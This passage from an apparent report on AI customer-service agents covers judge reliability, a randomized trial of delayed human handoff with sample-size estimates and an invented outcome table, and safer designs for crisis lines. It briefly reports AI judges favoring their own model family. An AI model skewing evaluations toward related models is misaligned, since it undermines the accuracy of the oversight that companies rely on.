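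The difference may come partly from the conversations. Ng and colleagues compared agents that ranged from weak to strong, which makes it easier to rank the conversations correctly. Atreya and colleagues asked for yes-or-no ratings of the bank's own agent, where the differences were probably smaller. Judging the timing of a handoff is more like the second task, because the judge has to notice when frustration begins within a single conversation. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

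An AI judge may also favor models related to it. All four judges that Ng and colleagues tested for this gave their own model family a larger advantage than any other. The effect was smallest for GPT-5 and largest for Llama 3.3 70B. A company should therefore avoid judging its agent with a model from the same family, and should check whether the judge and people agree on when customers become frustrated.

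### A trial that randomizes the delay

Only real handoffs can show how much a delay costs, and the existing field data can't isolate timing. A company could solve this problem by randomizing what happens after an alert:

1. The monitor raises an alert, and the software randomly assigns the customer to one of two groups.
2. In the first group, a human takes over at once.
3. In the second, the AI takes two more turns, and then a human takes over unless the customer has left or the problem is solved.

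The random choice comes after the alert, so both groups contain the same kinds of customers and problems. The same workers should serve both groups and receive the same notes. A customer who comes back during the trial should stay in the same group.

Anyone in the second group who asks for a human should get one immediately, and supervisors should be free to step in. These customers still have to count in the second group, because removing them would leave only the more patient ones. If 30 percent of the second group reach a human early and do as well as the first group, the measured effect of the delay would shrink by 30 percent, and the company would need about twice as many chats to detect it.

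The company also has to count customers who never reach a human. This invented example follows 1,000 customers in each group:

| | Immediate handoff | Two more AI turns |
|---|---|---|
| The AI solves the problem | None | 100, of whom 20 come back |
| The customer leaves | None | 200, of whom 140 come back |
| A human takes over | 1,000, of whom 430 come back | 700, of whom 301 come back |
| Retrial rate after a human takeover | 43% | 43% |
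| Retrial rate for everyone | 43.0% | 46.1% |

If the company looked only at customers who reached a human, the delay would seem harmless. But among all customers, 31 more came back with the same problem. In other circumstances, the same omission could make the delay look worse than it was, because the AI would have solved the easy cases and left the hard ones to the humans.

Repeat contacts and ratings both miss some customers, so the company should also check whether customers buy again over the next few months, and phone a random sample to ask whether the problem was solved. Purchase records are most useful for tracking customers who leave without saying anything, but purchases depend on many other things, so detecting an effect may require a much larger trial.

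### How many chats the trial needs

For retrials, the number of customers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the retrial rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 reflects common standards for trials, which are an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false positive.

Suppose 43 percent of customers come back after an immediate handoff, which fits the spread of the Taobao data, and 49 percent after a delayed one. The formula gives 1,079 chats per group, or about 1,100. Alibaba's sentiment monitor flagged 972 chats in 17 days, about 57 a day, so collecting 2,200 chats for the two groups would take about 39 days.

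The gap between emotional escalations and similar human chats was six points, and two extra turns would probably do less harm than that. At the earlier rough estimate of 1.5 points per round, the difference would be about 3 points. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many chats, or about 4,300 per group. The trial would take around 150 days with the 302 workers who supervised the AI in Alibaba's experiment, but the company could finish in about 15 days with 3,000.

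Ratings would be less precise. If 30 percent of customers left one, a trial with 1,100 chats per group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more on the five-point scale. The delay might also affect who leaves a rating.

A company could run the same trial for technical alerts, to see whether delay does less harm when the customer isn't upset. Comparing the two effects takes more data than measuring either one. To detect a 6-point difference between them, the company would need about 4,300 chats for each type of alert. The total would be four times that of the first trial.

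The trial also can't show whether the alert itself came too late. To find out, the company could add a second, lower threshold. When a chat reached it, the software would randomly either hand off immediately or wait for the usual alert. The comparison would have to include every chat that reached the lower threshold, even if it never triggered the usual alert.

### Crises

Nobody should run the first version of this trial with people in danger. Keeping a suicidal person or someone with chest pain in a chat with an AI for two more turns after an alarm could be fatal. The person may also leave during those turns, and nobody can properly ask for consent to a delay during an emergency.

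A service can instead test earlier handoffs. Suppose it now connects people to a counselor when their estimated risk reaches 60 percent. It could randomly assign some people to be connected at 40 percent and the rest at 60. Nobody would need a higher risk score than they do now, and anyone who asked for a counselor or described an immediate danger would still get one at once.

But the extra handoffs could lengthen the queue and so harm people at higher risk. The service would need to reserve places for urgent cases and stop the test if waits passed a set limit. A crisis line already short of counselors may not be able to run even this version.

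A service can also introduce earlier handoffs at one clinic or region at a time, as Kaiser did with its hospital alerts. If it randomizes the order, it can compare sites that have changed with sites still waiting over the same months. This suits services that can't train everyone at once. But a trial with only a few sites can give a misleading result if one of them has an unusual month.

Services can also review near misses, in which someone noticed a danger late but no one was harmed. Two reviewers should separately read the conversation one turn at a time, without knowing the ending, and use written criteria to mark where they would have called for a human. Knowing what came later would make the warning signs look clearer than they were.

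A review can find causes that an overall rate doesn't show, such as a timely alert that no nurse answered for 20 minutes. It can't show how many people an earlier handoff would have saved. Reviewers also need a random sample of conversations without alerts, because the list of near misses leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.
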